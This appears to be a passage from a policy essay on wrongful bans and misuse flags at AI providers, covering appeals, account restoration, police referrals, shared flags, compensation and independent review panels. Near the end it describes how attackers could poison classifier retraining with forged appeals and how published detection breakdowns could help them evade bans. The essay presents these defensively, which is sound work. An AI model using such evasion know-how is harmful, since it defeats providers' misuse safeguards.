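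Even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people overall, it may not be the better choice for deciding appeals. The software has already misjudged everyone it wrongly banned, so their appeals need a reviewer who makes different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 innocent people appeal. A person who misjudges 20% of them, independently of the software's errors, leaves 200 banned. An AI that makes fewer mistakes overall but repeats half of the software's errors leaves 500 banned.

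### Meta's wrongful bans

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business through Meta accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes the appeal as automated. Meta's spokesman replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. This reply addresses the complaint about Meta's new tools but doesn't address the complaint that the appeal was automated.

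Meta has admitted that it wrongly refused some appeals. In June 2025 it permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after a post showing her with her daughter. She appealed almost at once, but the appeal failed. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) reports that Meta apologised and restored the account after ABC News contacted the company. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents and complained to the FTC, but according to Constantin, nothing worked until the *Times* intervened.

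Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, in September 2026, and she said it rejected her appeal within minutes. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, but a chatbot closed her case. Meta has not publicly explained the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a mistake.

Newspapers choose striking cases, so their reports can't show how often Meta's appeals fail. Meta's published error rates can't either, because they cover only removals of content, not accounts or appeals. In January 2025 a senior executive said that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's later reports put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. These figures could both be true. If Meta removed 1% of all content and 10% of those removals were wrong, it would have wrongly removed 0.1% of all content. More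 than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

### The November 2026 ChatGPT deactivations

From November 7, ChatGPT users, including some who paid $200 a month, reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified.

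One user said that OpenAI had closed his account over an alleged link to another banned account, which he denied having, and had refused his appeal after about an hour. Another, who had paid for about four years, said that OpenAI refused a first appeal within minutes and a longer second one in roughly one minute. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) quoted this user's post: "That's too fast for anyone to have read it." In an earlier case, Vetalsmirnov's *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* reported a refusal within seconds. OpenAI's staff then followed up on the support case.

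If these times are right, a person is very unlikely to have considered the faster appeals. The bans may still have been right. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, said that the closures fell most heavily on accounts linked to bulk registration, shared payment cards, resold API credit or suspected copying of models. Software could quickly confirm that two accounts shared a card, but not whether the second account belonged to the same person, a colleague or a thief.

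OpenAI's support account told one banned user that it couldn't handle account appeals on a public forum, and pointed him to the link in the ban email, the appeal form and the help centre. It gave no reason for the ban. The user said he belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work and used a physical security key. If so, OpenAI already knew who he was and could have asked him about anything suspicious before closing the account. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report from the Chinese business newspaper 每经网, says that by the evening of November 8 OpenAI had not published an announcement or said how many accounts it had banned.

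### Whether appeals correct mistakes

Reversals by outside bodies suggest that large platforms' own reviews miss many errors. When Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, could see the content, it overturned about two-thirds of decisions on restricted goods and more than half of those on adult nudity. But Courthouse News reported that the centre also rules for many users by default because platforms don't supply the content. The centre's representative said platforms routinely failed to cooperate over account suspensions. Totals that include default rulings are therefore weaker evidence of wrongful bans than they appear.

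Experiments have mostly measured whether people think appeals are fair. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation in a large online experiment. No form of appeal led people to rate the decisions as fairer, or the system as more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal did. Some participants used their appeals to object to automation itself.

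In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a quick result and a chance to take part. But they also tended to think a process fair if it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome, and an attacker would rate a lenient reviewer highly by that standard.

A provider can measure accuracy by submitting appeals from test accounts like those suggested earlier for audits. It could randomly give half of the accounts an open text box and the other half a request for a specific document. If the request helps innocent accounts more than guilty ones, the provider should adopt it, whether or not users say they like it.

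## Repairing the harm after a wrongful flag

Suppose the hotel chain confirms the penetration tester's contract and the reviewer lifts the ban. The tester can log in again, but her subscription may have lapsed, her colleagues may still be locked out, and her record may still show a violation that would make any later penalty heavier.

### What the provider has to undo

| What the flag affected | What the provider should do |
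|---|---|
| Her access | Reopen the account with the same models, settings and trusted access as before |
| Her data | Restore conversations, files and memories, and cancel any scheduled deletion |
| Her payments | Refund the days she couldn't use, return prepaid credit and reinstate the subscription |
| Linked accounts | Reopen any accounts it closed because of hers, and unblock her card and phone number |
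| Her organisation | Reconnect colleagues, access keys and integrations |
| The internal flag | Mark it as overturned, so that it no longer counts towards a penalty |
| Copies sent elsewhere | Send a correction to everyone who received the flag |

A reviewer who undoes the changes caused by a wrongful flag one at a time can easily miss some. If software records each change under the flag's number, overturning the flag can reverse them all at once.

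The provider should keep the flag on record for audits but hide it from staff and software that decide penalties. Deleting it would lose the evidence of the provider's mistake, but if it stays unmarked in the user's file, the next reviewer will take it for a genuine violation.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some ChatGPT accounts. On its status page, OpenAI blamed "an issue" but did not explain it. A system fault apparently caused the suspensions, rather than a finding that these users had broken a rule. The case is therefore evidence of how well OpenAI can restore accounts in bulk, but not of how well it judges misuse.

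OpenAI restored access first and dealt with money later, according to a timestamped copy of its updates in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). It began investigating at 1:26 pm, and within two hours it said it had suspended accounts by mistake and was restoring them. At 4:09 it declared all services recovered, but three hours later staff were still working through subscriptions and credits. By 8:53 everyone affected should have received an email, but at 9:19 staff were still finding more affected users. OpenAI posted its last update at 6:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after the first.

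Restoring access before issuing refunds makes sense, because a locked-out user loses working time every hour but can usually wait a day for a refund. However, Pulsetic lists the incident as lasting only 2 hours and 42 minutes. A provider that measured an incident only until people could log in again would leave most of the repair out of its figures.

Some users say that OpenAI left them out when it restored banned accounts. A computer science student wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that OpenAI had banned him on June 5 and he had appealed for days without a reply, while others banned at about the same time had got their accounts back. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, claimed that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who had waited but not of those who had appealed early and lost. Support staff had told Madbaron that they couldn't reopen a final decision,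 even one made "before a broader fix was in place".

OpenAI's staff later said that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually, so the ban may have been unrelated to the fault. But the earlier reply suggests that a refused appeal could exclude someone from a bulk correction, which would penalise people for appealing promptly.

A provider can use its own logs to find everyone affected by a detection fault, including people who never appealed and people whose appeals were refused. It should also check when the fault began, which may be earlier than the first wave of complaints. If the fault suspended 10,000 accounts and staff had separately found misuse on 50 of them, the provider can keep those 50 closed and reopen the rest. A refused appeal shouldn't count as a separate finding if the reviewer only confirmed the faulty suspension.

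### Preventing a second wrongful flag

Restoring the tester's account does not change the classifier or the work she does, so her next contract will probably trigger the same flag. Fikre faced a similar risk of being put back on the No Fly List after the government removed him.

US agencies have three tools for travellers whom they have confused with someone on the watchlist, as GAO describes:

- Customs and Border Protection creates an override record, which indicates that officers should not send the traveller for extra inspection in future.
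- The TSA adds the traveller to its Cleared List, which helps prevent the same mistake in airport screening.
- The redress programme may issue a redress control number, a seven-digit number that the traveller enters when buying a plane ticket.

These tools offer much more to people like the 21 applicants who were not on the watchlist than to the other 268, who were. Even for the 21, the benefit is hard to measure, because GAO says only that the agencies "may" prevent repeated mistakes this way and doesn't report how many stops they have avoided. The border and airport records are also separate, so clearing a traveller in one place may not help in the other.

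An AI provider could copy the Cleared List most directly when it has confused two people. If it bans a user because her account seems connected to an attacker's, and then learns that the two users only shared an office network, it can record that their accounts are unrelated. The record should stop its software from making the same link again.

The penetration tester needs a different kind of record, because the provider knew whose account it was but misjudged what she was doing. Her clearance could state which work the reviewer accepted, what evidence he checked and when it expires. It might cover trying to get past login pages on clients' websites, for example, but not developing ransomware.

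The clearance should change what happens after a flag. The classifier should stay on, because an account exempt from it would be valuable to thieves. The provider could still block a dangerous request immediately, but a person would have to read the clearance and the conversation before imposing a more severe restriction.

The provider should also suspend the clearance when there are signs that someone else is using the account. Suppose intruders take over one in 1,000 cleared accounts each month. The chance that an intruder is using hers is 0.1%, far below the 1.4% at which a temporary block was worthwhile in the earlier example. If logins from an unfamiliar device occur in 90% of takeovers but for only 5% of honest users in a month, such a login raises the chance to about 1.8%, so the provider should block risky requests until she confirms the login with a physical security key. This takes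 her a few seconds, and the intruder probably can't do it.

A wrongly flagged user could also receive a case number to quote in later appeals, so that the next reviewer can find the earlier file. The number shouldn't give access to anything by itself, because an intruder who reads the user's email will have it too.

### The father whom Google reported

A provider can correct its own records, but it has much less control over a flag it has sent to somebody else. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period. The clearing house reviews such reports and passes them to the police.

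Most of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse in uncatalogued images. The classifier can reveal a child who is being abused now, but it assesses each picture without information about why someone took it.

Google's software wrongly flagged a father in San Francisco, whose case Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021 he had photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. Google also reported him.

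The police obtained the father's searches, messages, location history and photographs from Google, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had not been able to reach the father, whose phone number and email no longer worked. The father sent the police's conclusion to Google, which still refused to restore the account. A Google representative told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. The company also pointed to an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which the father thought must have shown a private family moment.

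A police decision shouldn't automatically bind a provider, because a provider's rules can forbid things that are legal. But the investigator knew about the medical appointment, while Google's reviewers were apparently looking for a visible symptom. Google should have reconsidered the case using the police's findings, told the father about the video so that he could explain it, and at least returned his harmless files.

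### Tumbler Ridge and the rules on police referral

OpenAI faced the opposite criticism after deciding not to report a user. In June 2025 its software flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. After human review, the company banned the user but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five children and a staff member at a local school, and then herself. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

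O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the account didn't meet the company's threshold for a referral because staff had found no "credible and imminent planning" in it. After police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referral. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped to assess hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the banned account under these rules. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds for detecting possible violence.

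Nobody has shown that a referral to the police would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Victims and their families have filed 37 lawsuits. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that the province also sued in September. The families allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that management chose only to ban the account. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, writes that OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved. He adds that a company may face claims for negligence if it stays silent and for breach of privacy if it reports.

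According to the website SeekYourSounds, OpenAI has argued against reporting users too freely because a police visit can distress the account holder. But the possible harm from a missed attack is so great that a referral can be justified even when the user is probably harmless. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals over possible violence. If one in twenty of those users would have hurt someone, about 190 would not have. The company hasn't said how many of its referrals were mistaken.

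One of the cases OpenAI has cited as a success concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

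If he turns out to be innocent, no correction will give him back those 54 days, so the provider has to take most of its precautions before it makes a referral. It should send both sides of the conversation, since a threat typed in reply to a prompt for a crime story reads differently without the prompt. It should also state what its reviewers were unsure about and whether the user has disputed the flag.

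The provider should keep a list of everyone it has told about a flag. If it later overturns the flag, it can send each of them a correction and ask them to pass it on. In the Brazilian case, the correction would go back through the FBI and the ministry. OpenAI already sends supplemental reports to the child exploitation clearing house and could send corrections the same way. The police may still have good reasons to continue, but they should know that the provider has overturned its flag.

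### Whether AI companies share lists of banned users

A person mistakenly banned from Claude would be much worse off if OpenAI and Google banned her too. No public document seems to describe a shared list of banned users, but AI companies exchange information that could identify some of those users.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*). Threat information may include "potential threat actors" and cyber-threat indicators, which in ordinary security work are details such as an attacker's internet addresses. The forum's *Progress Update* gives less personal examples of what members have already shared, such as collections of prompts that get past safeguards.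 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that those three companies were also using the forum to detect competitors copying their models.

Anthropic joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Membership doesn't show that Anthropic gives GIFCT the names of banned users.

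Companies share information about individual accounts through Lantern, a programme against child sexual exploitation. When a participant finds abuse, it can send the others a signal, such as an account or a web address. According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, 31 companies took part in 2025, and signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts. The report's summary doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell from it whether AI providers are among them.

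Lantern's participants are supposed to assess a signal and investigate before acting on it. The consultancy BSR, which examined the programme's effects on human rights, warned that companies might still remove accounts over unverified signals. It recommended quality checks and, for high-risk signals, either manual expert review or a checklist for the sender to complete before sharing them.

Copies of a flag can also look like independent evidence. In the earlier example, one flag raised the odds of misuse from 1:10,000 to 9:100. Suppose a second company bans the user only because of that flag, and the first company then treats the ban as another detection of the same strength. The first company would calculate odds of 81:1, or almost 99%, even though the ban added no new evidence and the true chance of misuse was still about 8%.

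Every shared flag should name the company that made it, so that recipients can recognise copies of it, and should expire unless that company renews it. A recipient should act only on what it finds in its own records. If the first company overturns the flag, the others should review any restriction that depended on it and confirm that they have done so.

### Compensation

If the tester pays $200 a month and the ban lasts 11 days, a refund for that time comes to about $73. If she also lost a three-day job worth $3,000, the refund would cover only about 2% of what the ban cost her.

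Providers rarely promise more than refunds. After an outage on June 10, 2025, OpenAI gave a credit to paying ChatGPT customers in South Korea and nothing to free users. It told API customers that it wasn't liable for special damages, which can include business lost because of a failure.

US courts may not help much either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court distinguished between false flags that a company had sent to others and those it had kept in its own files. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold an alert saying that a customer might be on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names. In 2011, a car dealer saw the alert and refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of false alert, and a jury awarded them about $60 million in total.

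The court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those files to any business during the seven months the case covered. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to someone defamed in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Thomas dissented, thinking the risk to them was real enough for them to recover damages too, because nearly a quarter of the whole group had their alerts sent out within those seven months.

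An internal flag that never leads to a restriction is like the unsent letter in the drawer. A ban does more harm, because the user loses a service she may have paid for. A flag sent to the police or another company resembles the alerts sent to car dealers. But in *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court decided only who could sue in federal court. A credit reporting statute entitled Ramirez to damages, and most banned AI users have no such law to rely on. US law also shields companies from most lawsuits over the child abuse reports it requires them to make. The father in San Francisco considered suing Google but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 it might cost.

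A provider could voluntarily refund users for the time they were wrongly banned, without waiting for them to ask. It could also pay for documented losses, up to a published limit, if it ignored clear evidence or missed its own deadline. Without the limit and the proof of loss, some people might provoke bans to get paid. The money should come from a budget that the appeals team doesn't control, so that reviewers have no reason to uphold doubtful bans to save money.

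### Using overturned cases to correct the classifier

A provider that overturns a ban doesn't always need to change its classifier. When a security tester's contract is the only evidence that her conversations were innocent, retraining the classifier to treat them as harmless would also let through attackers who send the same requests. The provider should instead ask about permission before it bans anyone.

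The reviewer should therefore record why each ban was wrong:

| Cause | Example | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misread the text | A recruiter pastes résumés that mention exploit development | The classifier |
| Evidence outside the conversation cleared the user | The tester's contract | The questions asked before a ban |
| The rule was unclear | Reviewers disagree about taking apart one's own television | The rule, and then the classifier |
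| Someone else used the account | An intruder writes malware | Login security |
| A system fault | The suspensions of June 2026 | The faulty software |

If the classifier misread a harmless résumé as an attack, retraining it on that example alone might teach it to ignore anything that resembles a résumé. The provider can write varied harmless examples, along with attacks hidden in résumés, and check that the retrained classifier tells them apart. The provider should also use cases from random audits, not only from appeals.

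Attackers could exploit this process. A group might send borderline requests from many accounts, win some appeals with forged contracts, and so train the classifier to accept a certain phrase or technique. If the provider retrained on 500 overturned bans for reverse engineering and one such group had supplied 100 of them, a fifth of the examples would come from people trying to corrupt the classifier.

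The provider can make it harder for attackers to weaken the detector through false appeals by training only on cases where it independently confirmed the user's evidence, and by limiting how many come from accounts that share a card, device or employer. Before releasing a new version, it should test it on a private collection of known attacks and reject it if it misses noticeably more of them than the old one. The provider can still reopen an account whose case is unsuitable for training, because a reviewer needs less certainty to restore one account than to change the rules for everyone.

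Once a corrected classifier passes these tests, the provider should run it on the conversations that led to earlier bans. If it no longer flags some of them, reviewers can reconsider those bans and reopen accounts whose owners never appealed.

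## Independent review and public reporting

The penetration tester can answer the claim that she lacked permission, but if the provider says that secret signals justify her ban, she has to take its word for it. US judges read secret evidence about people on the No Fly List, but Khalid waited almost four years between the TSA's decision and the court's. A lawsuit over a chatbot account would usually cost more than the account is worth. Some other bodies can check a decision like this without a lawsuit.

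### The UN ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations it links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Governments must freeze their assets and restrict their travel. In 2009, a year after the EU lost its first case against Kadi, the Security Council created an ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to come off this list. A petition goes through five stages:

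1. The ombudsperson checks the petition. Someone who has applied before must supply new information.
2. The ombudsperson asks the relevant governments for information and evidence. This took six months in cases from 2023 and early 2024, but the deadline was four months for a case accepted in March 2025.
3. Over the next two to four months, the ombudsperson interviews the petitioner, in person if possible, to hear their answers and judge their credibility.
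4. The ombudsperson writes a report with a recommendation and presents it to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members.
5. The committee decides, and the petitioner receives a redacted copy of the report.

The committee can't easily reject a recommendation to remove someone. Under a 2011 rule called reverse consensus, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members vote to keep them on it or one member refers the case to the full Security Council. Recent decisions fit this rule. The committee kept three people on the list on the day it heard the ombudsperson's report, and removed two others about two months after hearing the reports on them. Each of the five cases took 12 to 14 months.

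The UN ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to list someone today, not whether the original listing was right. According to the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), once a petitioner has given an explanation, governments that want to keep the listing must provide information to counter it. The office has 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information, but governments can still refuse to share it. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven governments didn't reply.

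By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions that went through the whole process, and had granted 72 (69%). The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) records that 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list as a result. The 69% is not an error rate for the whole list. Few listed people apply, perhaps because many don't know they can, and some of those removed may have belonged on the list years earlier.

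The *Greentree Workshop Report* (2022) found that lawsuits against these sanctions declined after the UN created the ombudsperson's office, while lawsuits over UN sanctions lists without an ombudsperson increased. This suggests that credible review can replace some litigation, though the lists also differ in other ways. In *The UN Security Council Ombudsperson*, Saura-Estapà judged the office highly effective despite its institutional shortcomings.

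Those shortcomings mostly concern money and independence. Richard Malanjum, the ombudsperson at the time, worked under a consultant's contract that depended on each budget. In one case the UN had no money for his travel, so he cancelled an interview with the petitioner and needed a two-month extension. Slow translation delayed other cases. Malanjum announced his resignation in March 2025.

Most people under UN sanctions can't use the ombudsperson. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, object that the UN still denies due process to people on its other lists, which are unrelated to terrorism. Those people apply for removal through a separate office, the Focal Point for Delisting. The Security Council strengthened that office's mandate in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for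 Delisting* (2024).

### Certified dispute bodies in the EU

The outside bodies that settle disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act handle far more cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, covers six social media services but no chatbots. Between November 2024 and August 2025 it received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them in scope. The service is free for users and takes 65 days on average.

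The centre made 10,285 decisions in the later period:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Ruled for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Platforms therefore lost 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre could examine the content. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) gave an overturn rate of more than three-quarters for the earlier period. That figure may also include default rulings, as may the 85.5% of decisions that platforms lost across all such bodies in late 2025.

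Defaults are most common when the user has lost an account. More than 5,000 suspension disputes fell within the centre's scope, but it received the content and decided the case in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and platforms sometimes say they can't find it or send only the user's profile description. An AI provider may ban someone for a pattern across hundreds of conversations, so it might have no single message to send. An outside reviewer would need all the conversations that formed the pattern.

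Platforms don't have to follow the rulings and don't consistently report whether they do, so nobody knows how often they comply. TikTok told the centre that it had carried out a ruling in favour of a suspended Romanian user. But of more than 1,000 rulings on hateful posts that three campaign groups had reported, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had followed. Platforms may be more willing to restore a user than to remove a post, so those rulings are weak evidence of how often platforms comply when the dispute is about a ban.

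### Regulators who inspect police files

In the EU, police can sometimes refuse to show a person the data they hold about him. He can then ask a data protection authority, the public regulator for personal data, to inspect the file for him, which lawyers call indirect access. The authority can have unlawful data corrected or deleted, but it may tell him only that it has made the necessary checks.

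A Belgian man received that reply after officials refused him a security clearance because he had attended ten demonstrations. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that he could challenge the regulator's decision in court. It also held that regulators must be able to tell people more when there is no need for secrecy.

Indirect access could help someone whom an AI provider has wrongly reported. Even if the police won't show her the report, the regulator can check whether the police still rely on a flag that the provider has overturned. But the regulator, like a special advocate, may not know her account of what happened.

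| Model | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to bind | Speed | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN ombudsperson | Independent mandate, insecure contract and budget | Where governments agree | Strong, through reverse consensus | 12 to 14 months recently | No fee, and a lawyer is optional |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Certified by a regulator, funded mainly by platforms' fees | Only what platforms send | None | 65 days on average | Free |
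| Data protection authority | Public regulator | Police files | Can order corrections | Varies | Usually free |
| US appeals court | Judges with life tenure | The secret record | Full | Almost four years for Khalid | Legal fees |

### An outside panel for AI providers

An AI provider could set up a panel that can see secret information, as the ombudsperson does, and works about as fast as the Appeals Centre. It could have nine members, including former judges, security researchers and a biologist, with three of them deciding each case. The panel would need technical staff who can search the flagged account's records and test the classifier.

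A user could apply to the panel if a second review upheld her permanent ban and the provider relied on evidence it wouldn't show her. The panel should also hear cases in which the provider has blocked a whole organisation or reported someone to the police. A user can't challenge a restriction she doesn't know about, so the provider should refer a case to the panel itself if it withholds notice for more than 21 days.

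Reserving the panel for severe cases keeps the cost manageable. In the earlier estimate, about 71,200 people asked for a second review in six months. If 2% of them went on to the panel, it would hear about 1,400 cases. At seven hours of work per case and $150 an hour, each case would cost $1,050, for a total of about $1.5 million. Hearing all 71,200 would cost about $75 million.

The panel would first ask whether the provider could safely tell the user more. It could then ask her questions without revealing the reason for them. If the ban depended on one signal, the panel's staff could run the classifier on, say, 200 harmless requests from other penetration testers. If the signal flagged 30 of them, the panel would know that it was responding to her profession, without having to tell her what the signal was.

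A ruling for the user could take effect after seven days unless the provider's chief executive rejects it in writing. This borrows from reverse consensus by making inaction favour the user. The provider should publish how many rulings it rejects. A provider that doesn't send the panel its records within 14 days should have to reopen the account, though it could keep blocking dangerous requests. This would stop providers from defeating a review by withholding evidence, which platforms can do at the Appeals Centre.

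The law would generally prevent the panel from viewing suspected child abuse images. But in a case like the San Francisco father's, the panel could still read the nurse's request and the police's conclusion, and ask the provider why it had disregarded them.

### Privacy, capture and misuse of the panel

A user who applies can agree to let the panel read her conversations, but her clients haven't agreed. The tester's chats may describe flaws that the hotel chain hasn't fixed. Panel members should therefore read the records on the provider's systems, with unrelated names removed, and keep no copies. Because this arrangement gives the provider some control over what panel members see, the panel's staff should be able to search the original records for anything missing.

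The provider would pay for the panel, so members who want to keep their posts might avoid ruling against it. Fixed terms without reappointment would remove that temptation. The provider could also pay several years' costs in advance into a trust it doesn't control. Meta similarly committed $130 million in 2019 to a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions. Malanjum's cancelled interview shows why the budget matters as much as the appointment. Outsiders know about that interview because he described it in a public report, so the panel should also be free to publish without the provider's approval.

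Payment per case can instead bias decisions toward users. Users in the EU choose which certified body hears their dispute, and platforms pay most of the fees, so a body could attract business by ruling for users. A panel with a fixed budget would not have this incentive. Several AI companies could share a panel, which would make it less dependent on any single company and more affordable for smaller ones. But the panel would have to keep each company's cases separate, or a ban at one company could count against the user at another.

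Attackers would also apply to the panel. They would learn little from a decision that names no detection signals, but they could compare successful applications to find out which documents convince the panel. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people removed from the UN sanctions list, but acknowledged that governments might then share less information. For a panel that reviews AI misuse flags, publishing a yearly summary of the mistakes it found would be safer than publishing individual decisions. The panel could also return repeat applications that contain nothing new, as the UN ombudsperson does. Because panel members would be targets for bribery and hacking, the provider should log everything they open.

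### What providers should publish

Most wrongly flagged people would never reach the panel, so outsiders also need figures that show how the whole process performs. Anthropic publishes three of them worldwide:

| Figure | In Anthropic's worldwide totals? | Could it help an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions by ground and type | Only a total for bans | Little, unless the categories reveal detection methods |
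| Share decided by software alone | No | Little |
| Appeals, by ground | Only a total | Little |
| Reversals, by ground | Only a total | Little |
| Median time to decide an appeal | No | Little |
| Error rate from a random audit | No | Little, unless it is broken down by signal |
| Cases in which notice was withheld | No | Yes, if broken down by small area or short period |

OpenAI does not publish such worldwide totals, and Google's EU complaint figures do not include Gemini. Anthropic's EU report covers only parts of Claude.ai, and the company says the required templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

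Appeal figures that combine all grounds can hide the overturn rate for misuse, which matters most to someone accused of it. In the hypothetical split used earlier, 159,200 of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals concerned misuse. The overturn rate for misuse would be 1.3% if 2,000 of the company's 42,000 reversals were in those cases, and 19% if 30,000 were.

Providers should report separate median times for successful and refused appeals, along with the share of appeals that took more than 30 days. A single median can be misleading. If a provider refused 60% of appeals within a minute and took two months over the rest, its median time would be under a minute. Providers should also report how often reviewers disagreed with the software, because a provider could report that people made every decision even if they only clicked "confirm".

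The audited error rate should come with the sample size, the margin of error and the share of cases that reviewers couldn't decide. The panel could decide 100 of the audited cases itself, without seeing what the provider's reviewers decided, to check whether they were too lenient towards their own company.

Most of these figures are safe to publish because an attacker already knows which of his accounts the provider has banned. He would learn much more from a breakdown by detection method. If a report showed that 70% of bans came from linked payment cards, he would use a different card for each account. He could also use the average time between a first violation and a ban to estimate how long a new account would last. Providers should give such details to the panel and leave them out of public reports.

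Figures on withheld notices need the most care. If a provider reported one case in Iceland in May, an attacker there whose answers had recently become worse could guess that the case was his. He could learn almost nothing from a worldwide six-month total published some months later, but the public could still see whether the provider had withheld notice 40 times or 40,000.
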